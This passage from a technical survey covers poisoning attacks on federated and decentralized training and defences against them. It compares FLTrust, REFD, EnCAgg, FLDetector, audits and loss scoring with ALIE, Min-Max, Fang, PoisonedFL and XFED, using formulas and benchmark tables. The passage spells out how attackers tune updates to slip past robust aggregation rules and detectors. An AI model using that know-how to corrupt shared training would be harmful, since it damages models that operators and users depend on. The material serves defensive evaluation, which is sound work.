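Cao and colleagues also drew a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. In an even mix of ten classes, each class makes up 10%.

| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack on FLTrust | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% | 12% | 16% |
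| 60% | 21% | 68% | 15% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 16% | 90% |

A test without attackers can easily miss this problem. On Fashion-MNIST, a root dataset with 80% of its images from one class raised the clean error by only five points, but the model was useless under attack. An operator should therefore test a root dataset under attack before relying on it.

The size of the root dataset mattered less than its balance. Increasing it from 100 to 500 examples lowered the error on MNIST only slightly. The paper's theory, however, gives a much weaker guarantee for small datasets, because its error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For a model with millions of parameters, 100 examples make the bound too loose to be useful. The proof also assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, so only experiments support using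 FLTrust when clients' data differ.

Cao and colleagues cite Google as a company that collected trusted data by having employees type on Gboard. But employees may write differently from the public. If few of them write about hospitals, updates from a nurse who types "ward" could get a low trust score in every round.

### Testing each client's model on reference data

A server with labelled data can also run each client's model and check its predictions. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed REFD, a defence of this kind against attackers who train on synthetic images. These attacks tend to produce models that favour one class or are unsure about everything, so REFD measures both faults on a reference dataset with equal numbers of examples from each class.

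The balance value *B* is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of predictions per class. The confidence value *V* is the average probability that the model gives its preferred answer. With equal weight on both, the score is

$$D = \frac{2BV}{B+V},$$

and the server drops a fixed number of clients with the lowest scores.

With 20% of clients malicious and data that differed greatly between clients, REFD kept accuracy on Fashion-MNIST above 70% under both synthetic-data attacks, while Bulyan reached about 40%. When the data differed more moderately, REFD came within two points of plain averaging's attack-free accuracy of 82% under one version of the attack and fell about ten points short under the other. Huang and colleagues didn't compare REFD with plain averaging when no attackers were present, so it is unknown how much accuracy REFD loses in that case. In the reported results,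 they used the test images both as reference data for choosing updates and to measure the model's accuracy. Using 1,000 reference images instead of 10,000 made no significant difference.

REFD's formula doesn't really give the two values equal weight. For example, with 1,000 reference images in ten classes, a malicious update that leaves the model unsure, with a confidence of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 10 predictions per class, scores 0.15. An update from an honest client with slightly skewed data, with a confidence of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 15, scores only 0.12, so REFD would drop the honest client first.

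REFD also does not check whether a model's predictions are correct. A model that calls every 0 a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on makes perfectly balanced and possibly very confident predictions, all of them wrong. Measuring accuracy on the same labelled images would reveal this without running the model again. REFD was weaker than other defences against Min-Max, an attack that pushes the average as far as possible while keeping the malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as those are to each other. Huang and colleagues recommend combining REFD with another defence.

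### Using known honest clients to identify a cluster

Trusted clients can take the place of trusted data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows at least two honest clients, and at most half of all the honest ones. In each round:

1. The server projects the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It sets a radius from the distances between the known honest clients, choosing one near the short end of the range.
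3. It groups updates that lie close together by that measure. It keeps the group that contains the known honest clients, or the nearest one, and sets isolated updates aside.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the kept group. The server then groups everything again, and these points can link isolated honest updates to the main group.
5. The server averages the real updates in the final group with equal weights.

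The second grouping is meant to keep honest clients with unusual data from being excluded. The server also requires members of the first group to lie within three radii of a known honest client, to stop attackers from joining it through a chain of closely spaced updates.

These accuracies were measured on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. FLGuardian, another clustering defence, examines updates layer by layer, without any clients known to be honest.

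| Method | No attack | ALIE, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% | ALIE, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

FLTrust does much worse here than in its original tests, which included neither ALIE nor Min-Max. It still prevents 10 to 19 points of accuracy loss when 10% of clients are malicious, but its accuracy is more than 20 points below its level without an attack.

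When 10% of clients are malicious, FLGuardian does almost as well as EnCAgg, so knowing some honest clients brings little benefit. At 60%, knowing them makes a very large difference, because a server without a reference can't tell which group is honest. However, each malicious client decided at random in each round whether to send a poisoned update. If that 60% attacked half the time, only 30% of updates would be poisoned on average.

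When 60% of the 20 clients are malicious, only eight are honest, and the server may already know up to four of those. It could average only those four clients' updates. The important comparison is therefore between EnCAgg and a model trained only on the known honest clients, but the table doesn't include such a model.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracies but not false-positive rates, so it's unclear how many honest clients EnCAgg excludes or whether it keeps excluding the same ones. The artificial points appear to help very little. In a news-recommendation test, removing them lowered performance by about 0.1 points, while removing the projection lowered it by 0.7.

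The projection is also a weakness. EnCAgg checks updates in two dimensions but averages them in millions of dimensions, so an attacker can make an update look honest in those two and change it in the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for plain averaging. With 10% malicious, the scores were 97.5% and 95.5%, so the defence raised accuracy by only two points.

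Some simpler clustering defences always split the clients into two groups and discard the smaller one, even when nobody is attacking. One of these, DPFLA, lost only half a percentage point of accuracy without an attack in the same CIFAR-10 tests. But its accuracy was about 40% under ALIE and Min-Max when 10% of clients were malicious.

### Checking whether a client is consistent over time

FLDetector, which dates from 2022, keeps a history for each client. As the shared model changes, an honest client's gradient should change in a predictable way. The server predicts client *i*'s gradient in round *t* from its previous one:

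$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of how quickly gradients change as the parameters change. If that rate is 2 for some parameter and the model moves from 1.0 to 0.9, a client that sent 1.5 should now send about 1.3. The server averages each client's prediction errors over several recent rounds. If the clients fall into distinct groups, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

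Like client momentum, this method needs the same clients to return round after round, so it suits hospitals better than phones. It also wastes half a training run if the server detects an attack halfway through and has to restart.

The check works best on attackers who behave erratically, but an attacker can also behave consistently. Suppose a client trains a linear classifier with softmax outputs on all its data each round, and always flips the labels the same way. The gradient depends on the difference between the model's predictions and the labels. The fixed labels cancel out when the server compares one round with the next, so the gradient changes exactly as it would with correct labels, and the client is as predictable as an honest one.

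An attacker can also behave honestly in some rounds. If the server averages errors over ten rounds, a client that attacks in only one of them gets about a tenth of the score it would get by attacking in all ten. Honest clients become harder to predict when they train on small random batches or take many local steps. This may help explain why FLDetector made no errors on MNIST but excluded nobody on FEMNIST when Khan and colleagues tested it.

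### Keeping the defence off until there are signs of an attack

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea that a defence doesn't reduce accuracy while it is off. The server first compares clients' models with earlier ones for signs of an attack. It looks for individual malicious models and removes them only if it finds such signs.

Turning a defence on only when a detector signals an attack could make it worthwhile at much lower attack probabilities. Defence A in the earlier invented example loses 2 points without an attack and saves 20 under one, so leaving it on is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 9%. Suppose a detector wrongly turns it on in 10% of clean runs and correctly turns it on in 80% of attacked ones. The average loss in clean runs falls to 0.2 points and the average saving in attacked runs to 16, so the defence is now worthwhile above 0.2/16.2,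 or about 1.2%. This assumes that the detector reacts early enough for the defence to work normally.

False alarms add up over a long run, though. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round has a 99% chance of raising at least one in 500 attack-free rounds. If the defence turns off again after each false alarm, it runs in only about five of those rounds. If it stays on, nearly every attack-free run loses much of the accuracy it would lose with the defence on throughout.

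Like accuracy monitoring, detectors that look for change can miss an attack that stays steady from the first round. They can also flag ordinary events as attacks. For example, when evening comes in another country, the server may suddenly receive updates from phones that use a different language.

### Random audits when the data are public

In open training runs, anyone who has the data can repeat a client's calculation. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, used this to let participants check one another without a trusted server. A public random seed determines which examples each participant must use, so a participant can't choose its own data. The protocol combines audits with clipping:

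1. Each participant computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient.
2. The participants divide the gradient into sections. Each participant combines everyone's values for one section, using centred clipping, and sends the result to the others.
3. The participants jointly generate random numbers that nobody can predict or control. These decide who will act as a validator and whom each validator will check.
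4. A validator skips its own next gradient and repeats the other participant's calculation instead. If the results differ, it makes an accusation.
5. Everyone then repeats the disputed calculation. If the accusation is correct, they ban the accused, and if it is false, they ban the accuser.

A further random test checks that participants combined their sections correctly.

Clipping limits the damage an attacker can do in one round, and the audits limit how many rounds it can attack in. With 16 participants, one validator and one attacker, each attack has a 1 in 16 chance of detection. The attacker can therefore expect to make 16 attacks before the other participants ban it. Attacking less often delays the ban but doesn't increase the expected number of attacks.

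Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 16 participants, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. If the protocol picks validators and targets evenly at random, one validator should need about 37 steps on average to remove all seven. In the experiments, removing them all usually took fewer than 150 steps.

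With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except ALIE, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6 points, and weaker clipping raised it by 0.1. The reported accuracies under attack were measured after the bans, so they show that the model recovered but don't rule out temporary harm.

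They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines. Without an attack, the protocol raised the loss (the training error) by at most 1.3%. With seven malicious machines, the model recovered from the attacks they tried. They didn't test ALIE, which would be difficult for attackers to coordinate efficiently across real machines.

### Making the results match exactly

An audit that compares hashes works only if repeating the training honestly gives exactly the same numbers. Graphics processors may round differently or add numbers in a different order, which changes the hash completely. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs its rounding decisions and the auditor applies the same ones when repeating the training.

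Small rounding differences can also change which updates a robust rule selects. Suppose Multi-Krum averages five updates and two candidates for the last place have almost equal scores. A tiny rounding difference can then decide which one is chosen, and if the two differ by 1 in some parameter, the choice changes the average by 0.2. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) avoids this by using integer arithmetic. The method also permanently excludes any participant who signs two different updates for the same round, since the two signatures prove the offence. In a prototype with ten participants, three of them Byzantine, all honest participants computed identical results.

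Gillespie states that this guarantees consistency but not accuracy. If a participant sends the same poisoned update to everyone, signatures cannot prove a violation, and the aggregation rule still has to deal with the update.

Private data are a bigger problem because nobody else can repeat the calculation. Cryptographic proofs can show that someone trained correctly on secret data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes such a system and notes that it doesn't protect against poisoned data. For example, a hospital that flipped its labels and then trained correctly on them would pass the audit.

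### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Full recomputation takes a lot of compute when participants do a lot of work between averages. In Covenant-72B, they take 30 local steps, so checking one update exactly would mean repeating all 30. Measuring the update's effect on the model's loss takes much less work. Calculating a loss takes roughly a third of the work of a training step. A validator that measures the loss before and after an update, on both assigned and other text, calculates it four times. If each calculation uses as much text as one training step, the check takes about as much work as 1.3 steps, or 4% of the participant's work.

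Lidin and colleagues used this approach in Gauntlet, an incentive system they deployed in 2025 to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Anyone could join and earn tokens. Validators first checked that participants were online and working from the current model, then measured how much each update improved the loss, and kept a rating for each participant over time. Covenant-72B later used loss scores to judge updates when training a model 60 times larger.

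For untargeted poisoning, the loss is a more direct test than the distance from other updates, because the validator measures the loss on ordinary text, which is what an untargeted attacker wants to raise. The validator's text has to be unpredictable, or an attacker could send an update that lowers the loss on that text but harms the model elsewhere.

Weaker attacks can still pass. An update that improves the loss by a tenth as much as an honest one gets a positive score, but it takes up a place in the average and slows training. Ranking participants against one another makes such attacks harder. Loss scores also measure only the immediate effect, so they can miss an update that does its damage later and undervalue an honest one that takes time to help.

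Covenant-72B and Agora show that strangers' machines can train large models together, but neither run tested robustness to deliberate attack, because nobody set the number of attackers or trained the same model without them for comparison. Where participants earn tokens, many of those who cheat will be trying to get paid without doing the work, rather than to sabotage the model. Gorbunov and colleagues measured the effect of deliberate attacks, but on far smaller models.

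### What each check requires

| Check | What it needs | Clean cost in tests | Extra computation | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root dataset (FLTrust) | Clean data similar to the clients' | 0–2 points | One more client's training per round | An update partly aligned with the reference |
| Reference dataset (REFD) | Balanced data | Unknown | Running every client's model on the data | A balanced, confident model that is wrong |
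| Known honest clients (EnCAgg) | At least two | 0.5–0.8 points on images | Projection and clustering | Changes outside the two dimensions |
| History (FLDetector) | The same clients every round | Depends on false positives | Predicting every client's update | Consistent poisoning |
| Random audits | Public data and repeatable arithmetic | Between a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.6 points | 6–13% of the group's computing power | Attacks in unaudited rounds |
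| Loss scoring | Text that participants can't predict | Unknown | A few loss calculations per update | Small or delayed harm |

The accuracy losses without an attack were measured on different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The choice usually depends more on what the operator has available than on the accuracies. A phone maker can collect a root dataset but can't rely on the same phones returning in later rounds. A group of hospitals has records of its members' past updates and may include a member that everyone trusts. An open training run with public data can use audits if participants share their updates often, or loss scores if they take many training steps between updates.

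Combining checks can catch more attackers, but it can also exclude more honest clients. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attackers and exclude 10% of honest clients, and their errors are independent. A server that accepts only updates that pass both will miss 4% of attackers and exclude 19% of honest clients. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A client with rare data may fail both checks for the same reason, and an attacker who knows both can design an update to pass them. Combining clipping with audits avoids much of this problem because clipping limits an update's influence without excluding the client, and an audit leads to a ban only when other participants can repeat the calculation and confirm that the client cheated.

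## Testing the defence against attacks designed to evade it

A competent attacker sends updates that the server's defence is likely to accept. Two common test attacks, random noise and sign flipping, are not designed to do this. Suppose 10 of 50 clients send random vectors. If the vectors are about as long as honest updates, they mostly cancel out, and a plain average moves the model about a fifth more slowly. Much longer vectors can ruin a plain average, but they are the easiest updates to filter out. With sign flipping, too, more damaging updates are easier to detect. A defence that withstands both attacks may be good only at removing obvious outliers.

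It makes sense to test a defence against simple attacks first, such as random noise and sign flipping, and reject it if it fails. Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. In FLPoison, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, these two attacks were among the three most damaging of eight untargeted attacks, averaged over all the defences. But that average includes several defences built to stop backdoors, and Zhang and colleagues note that rules such as Krum and the median can deal with both attacks effectively.

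### Attacks that stay within the honest range

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, claimed that a few clients could defeat every existing defence by making small changes to many parameters. In their attack, ALIE, malicious clients send the following value for each parameter *j*:

$$v_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j .$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and *z* sets the strength of the attack. The attackers can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the data of the clients they control.

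Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and the honest values for one parameter have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. A majority is 26 clients, so the attackers need 16 honest clients whose values are further below the mean than their own. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about 16 of the 40 lie more than 0.25 standard deviations below the mean. The attackers therefore use *z* = 0.25 and send 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The 25th and 26th values in sorted order are then both −0.05, so the median is −0.05, which has the wrong sign even though no malicious value looks unusual. A trimmed mean with *f* = 10 gives about 0.12, and the undefended average gives 0.15, which is the closest of the three to the honest mean.

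The same reasoning gives *z* = 0.16 for four attackers among 20 clients and *z* = 1.4 for 24 among 50. So a defence that withstands ALIE with few attackers may have faced almost no attack.

In inner-product manipulation (IPM), the attackers send a small multiple of the honest mean with its sign reversed. Training makes progress only if the robust rule's output has a positive inner product with the honest mean, meaning that the two point in roughly the same direction. IPM exploits the fact that most guarantees limit the distance between these vectors but not the angle. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, the best possible robustness coefficient is 10/30, which allows an error of 0.58 standard deviations. If the honest mean is only 0.2 standard deviations from zero, the output can have the wrong sign and still satisfy the guarantee. This becomes more likely late in training, when the honest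 mean shrinks but the noise remains.

The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks test defences that judge updates by distance. In Min-Max, no malicious update is further from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits each malicious update's total squared distance to the honest updates. In a model with many parameters, honest updates scatter around their mean in different directions, so their deviations mostly cancel when averaged. Attackers can send updates that are about as far from the mean as an honest client's but all in the same direction, so their deviations add up. When honest clients' data vary more, attackers can move their updates further from the mean.

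In the Fang attack, from a 2020 paper, the attackers search for the most harmful update that the defence's aggregation rule will accept. If they don't know the rule, they assume one. The attack therefore shows how much a defence depends on keeping its method secret. The attack takes so much computation that, in a timing test by Zhang and colleagues, training took about 97 times as long as it did without an attack.

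### A test procedure

A thorough test has these steps:

1. Train plain averaging and the defence without an attack. Set the defence to tolerate the same number of attackers as in the attacked runs.
2. Run attacks that need progressively more knowledge. Noise, sign flipping and label flipping need almost none. Other attacks use the attackers' own data and the shared models from past rounds, then the honest clients' updates, and finally the rule itself.
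3. Design at least one attack against this particular defence, assuming the attacker knows its thresholds. The EnCAgg researchers did this when they tested updates that looked honest in the two dimensions their method checks.
4. Vary the share of attackers, going beyond the number that the defence is set to tolerate. Vary heterogeneity too, from evenly mixed data to data more uneven than the operator expects.
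5. Try several strengths of each attack. A stronger attack isn't always more harmful, because the defence may filter it out.
6. Repeat the runs with several seeds.
7. For each share of attackers and level of heterogeneity, report the lowest accuracy over all attacks and strengths. Give both peak and final accuracy, next to plain averaging's results in the same setting.

Testing every combination of six attacks, four shares, three levels of heterogeneity and three strengths takes 216 runs per seed, or 1,080 with five seeds. Running each combination once and then repeating only the worst few with new seeds takes less compute. The new seeds matter because the lowest of 216 noisy scores is partly due to chance.

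ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, standardises much of this. One configuration file specifies the numbers of honest and Byzantine clients, the division of data, the attacks, the rules and the training settings, so another team can use it to repeat the experiment. The library supports federated averaging and training with single gradient steps. It reports the worst-case peak accuracy for each number of Byzantine clients and level of heterogeneity.

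ByzFL also tunes ALIE and IPM automatically. In each round, it tries a range of strengths and picks the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. This is much better than using one fixed strength, but the most harmful strength in a single round may not do the most damage over a whole run. González and colleagues name four attacks (sign flipping, label flipping, IPM and ALIE), and none of them is planned across rounds. A user who wants a meaningful worst case should add others.

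### Which defences failed in FLPoison

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training methods and two levels of data heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Clients either took a single step between aggregations or trained for several local epochs, as in federated averaging. The data were either evenly mixed across clients or split unevenly with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Every client took part in every round.

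Eight of the attacks were untargeted model poisoning. The next table gives accuracy averaged over the defences. The first two columns average over all training settings, and the last two cover only MNIST with single steps.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, single steps, even data | MNIST, single steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
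| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 42.3% |
| ALIE | 57.6% | 70.1% | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| IPM | 56.4% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| Fang | 60.9% | 50.5% | 67.6% | 45.9% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% | 87.9% | 26.0% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% | 95.9% | 91.2% |

Attacks rank very differently on unevenly mixed data, and a test on evenly mixed data alone would have missed most of the damage from three of them. With single steps on evenly mixed MNIST data, Min-Max, Min-Sum and ALIE lowered accuracy by only eight to ten points. On uneven data, they were the three most damaging attacks and lowered it by 62 to 68 points.

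ALIE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small value of *z* that the standard formula gives, and recommend tuning *z* by hand. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the defences withstand ALIE on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark reports each defence's accuracy averaged over the eight attacks. The FLAME defence groups updates by direction, clips those in the main group to the median length, and adds noise.

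| Defence | MNIST, even data, single steps | MNIST, uneven data, single steps | CIFAR-10, uneven data, single steps | CIFAR-10, uneven data, several epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 43.9% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| Bulyan | 69.8% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 71.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
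| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Geometric median | 66.2% | 45.3% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Centred clipping | 73.2% | 46.8% | 54.3% | 64.1% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 52.1% | 26.4% | 24.2% | 44.7% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 52.3% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

On uneven MNIST data with single steps, six of the robust rules were no better than plain averaging: Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping. Bucketing followed by Krum did worse than plain averaging in all eight combinations of dataset, training method and heterogeneity. One likely reason is that each attacker contaminates a whole bucket.

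FLTrust had the highest average on both datasets, 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. It was also the only defence to average about 80% on uneven data. However, its trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case for it.

The training method also affects how well defences work. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, moving from single steps to several local epochs raised Multi-Krum's average accuracy from 46.0% to 71.5% and Bulyan's from 43.3% to 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer local training makes the statistics of honest updates more stable, so malicious updates are easier to detect. They conclude that every model-poisoning attack does more harm with single steps, but in their own averages for even MNIST data, ALIE left 88.7% accuracy with single steps and only 53.1% with several epochs.

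In a separate test on MNIST, the attackers' share rose from 10% to 48%. The average accuracy of FLTrust and DnC fell by only about one point, while Krum's fell by about 35 points and FLAME's by about 20. The untargeted attacks in this test were random noise, sign flipping and Fang, chosen because they did the most harm on average over all the defences, so other attacks may do more harm to FLTrust or DnC. The averages also don't show each defence's worst case.

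FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, couldn't run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't carry over to the new task. On a small MNIST model, DnC took 735 times as long per round as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times as long for Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the geometric median.

### Pushing in one direction throughout training

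Most attacks compute their malicious updates separately in each round, so the effects can cancel over time. Xie and colleagues measured how often malicious updates reversed direction on MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence. Under the Fang attack, about 10% of parameters changed sign from one round to the next during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. That share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

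PoisonedFL, a 2024 attack, keeps malicious updates from cancelling each other out across training rounds. The attacker randomly decides once whether to push each parameter up or down, then keeps pushing the same way until training ends. If the shared model stops moving in the chosen direction, the attacker assumes the server is filtering out the malicious updates and responds by sending smaller ones.

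An attack can move a parameter much further by pushing it in the same direction every round. If it moves the parameter by 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds, the total movement is 10 when the direction is constant, but typically only about 0.3 when the direction is random each round. In real training, honest updates work against this movement, but a defence that only weakens each malicious update may still let the damage build up.

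Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so about 17% were attackers, and sampled a tenth of the clients each round. They compared PoisonedFL with seven earlier attacks. PoisonedFL's attackers saw only the shared models and didn't know which defence was in use, whereas five of the earlier attacks had access to every genuine client's update. The table gives accuracies for two of the five datasets. FLCert, one of the eight defences, trains separate models on different groups of clients and takes a vote among their predictions.

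| Defence | MNIST: no attack | Worst earlier attack | PoisonedFL | Purchase: no attack | Worst earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.9% | 2.1% | 10.0% | 91.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.9% | 93.2% | 24.7% | 88.9% | 83.0% | 26.4% |
| Median | 95.3% | 91.3% | 13.5% | 83.3% | 49.8% | 29.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.9% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 91.7% | 30.0% | 46.1% |
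| Norm bounding | 97.7% | 69.0% | 9.7% | 91.7% | 74.0% | 29.3% |
| FLTrust | 96.6% | 87.4% | 11.4% | 78.6% | 34.8% | 32.7% |
| FLAME | 97.1% | 95.7% | 11.4% | 87.8% | 77.5% | 71.9% |
| FLCert | 96.7% | 93.5% | 11.9% | 81.7% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| FLDetector | 95.3% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

With FLAME, the model's accuracy on MNIST was at least 95.7% under all seven earlier attacks, but only 11.4% under PoisonedFL. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy to between 10% and 11% with every defence except FLAME, which kept it at 20%. The tests also used Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST. In 29 of the 45 pairs of defence and dataset, counting plain averaging as a defence, the model did little or no better than random guessing.

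Without an attack, FLTrust lost 12.8 points of accuracy on Purchase compared with plain averaging, far more than the zero to two points in its original tests. FLCert lost nearly ten points and the median lost eight, while norm bounding and the trimmed mean lost nothing.

Xie and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly on CIFAR-10. When there were only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, PoisonedFL still broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. It also worked when clients had similar data, a condition that weakens most earlier attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, changing the share of clients sampled each round made almost no difference.

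They also designed defences against their own attack. One detector looked for clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round, and another for clients whose updates were nearly identical. Both caught the original attack but failed once the attackers added some randomness to their updates, which shows why a defence needs to be tested against attackers who respond to it. Limiting how far the model could move from its starting point reduced the error, but the error remained high.

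### Attackers who don't coordinate

A defence might also depend on attackers working together, for instance by looking for clients that send similar updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested attackers who never communicate. Each attacker computes an honest update from its local data, then shifts it in the opposite direction by an amount based on how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds. Because honest updates share a direction, the attackers' shifts tend to push the same way too.

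Mouri and colleagues assumed that 20% of clients were malicious and used six datasets. They measured accuracy over the last tenth of training, so the measurement fully reflects a late collapse. They also tested PoisonedFL, using fake clients as the attackers. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost under each attack.

| Defence | MNIST: no attack | XFED | PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10: no attack | XFED | PoisonedFL |
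|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 83.6 | 86.5% | 76.5 | 62.4 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 8.3 | 82.4% | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 14.0 | 80.4% | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 4.7 | 81.6% | 21.9 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 3.6 | 84.3% | 67.5 | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 7.2 | 80.2% | 8.8 | 6.1 |

XFED was especially effective against FLAME, which it broke on MNIST with 5% of clients malicious. In a simulation of 50,000 clients with 500 sampled each round, XFED reduced accuracy by 68 points under FLAME and 16 points under Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues describe XFED as better than earlier attacks in almost all cases, but on CIFAR-10 PoisonedFL reduced the accuracy of median aggregation more than XFED did.

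FLTrust was the most consistent defence, losing 1.8 to 8.8 points of accuracy to XFED across eight test settings. Mouri and colleagues recommend it when the server can collect trusted data. As in its original tests, FLTrust needs that data to be balanced. On Purchase, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as they made the trusted data more biased. When the server has no trusted data and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious, they recommend Multi-Krum. But Multi-Krum is only the least bad option in these tests, because it lost 10 to 22 points to XFED when 20% of clients were malicious.

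The two papers report very different results for PoisonedFL. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 73 points with Multi-Krum, 85 with FLTrust and 86 with FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST, Mouri and colleagues measured losses of 4.7, 7.2 and 3.6 points with the same defences. The experiments also differed in their models, the division of data and the share of clients sampled. The length of training may also explain part of the gap, because the effect of a steady push builds up over time. Xie and colleagues trained for well over 2,000 rounds, and Mouri and colleagues for only 250. Neither result shows how dangerous PoisonedFL is in general. An operator should test a defence against it for as many rounds as the real training will take.

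### What a proof adds to a test

A defence's worst-case accuracy may be lower than the lowest score observed in testing, because an untried attack may do more harm, as FLAME's results on MNIST illustrate. Passing a test is useful evidence that a defence will withstand similar attacks under similar conditions, including the share of attackers, the heterogeneity, the training method and the number of rounds, but much weaker evidence that it will withstand a new strategy.

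A proof covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including ones nobody has invented yet. It can also show that no defence could work in some settings, such as when the share of attackers is above the breakdown point. But most proofs about robust rules bound the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, or the size of the gradient at the end of training. As Xie and colleagues point out, a bounded change in the parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in the error rate.

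FLCert comes closer to what an operator wants because its guarantee is about accuracy, but it tolerates very few attackers. Xie and colleagues used ten groups of clients. If all ten models would classify an image correctly without an attack, four malicious clients in different groups could change at most four votes, and the correct answer would still win by six to four. With five in different groups, the guarantee no longer holds. Four clients out of 1,440 is less than 0.3%, whereas 17% of the clients in the experiment were fake.

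An operator can use a proof to reject a rule that has no guarantee for the planned number of clients and attackers, but testing is the only practical way to estimate how many points of accuracy the remaining rules would save or lose. If a rule's guarantee covers the planned attack but its accuracy collapses in a test, the operator should rely on the test result, because the guarantee may be true but too loose to protect the model.

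## Combining the defence with privacy protection

Almost every defence described so far needs the server to examine each client's update. Federated learning keeps the training data on the clients, but the updates can still reveal that data. Someone who sees a gradient can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the training set, or even reconstruct the record. An operator who promises privacy may therefore have to hide individual updates from the server, which also prevents the server from checking them for poisoning.

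### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have the updates 3, 5 and 60, and all sums wrap around at 100, so that 131 becomes 31 and −14 becomes 86:

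| Client | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +41, +87 | 31 |
| B | 5 | −41, +22 | 86 |
| C | 60 | −87, −22 | 51 |

The three messages add up to 168, which wraps to 68, the true sum, because the masks cancel. Any other three updates with the same sum could have produced the same messages. If C is an attacker, the median would limit the damage by returning 5. But the server knows only the sum, so it can compute only the average, 22.7.

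### Differential privacy

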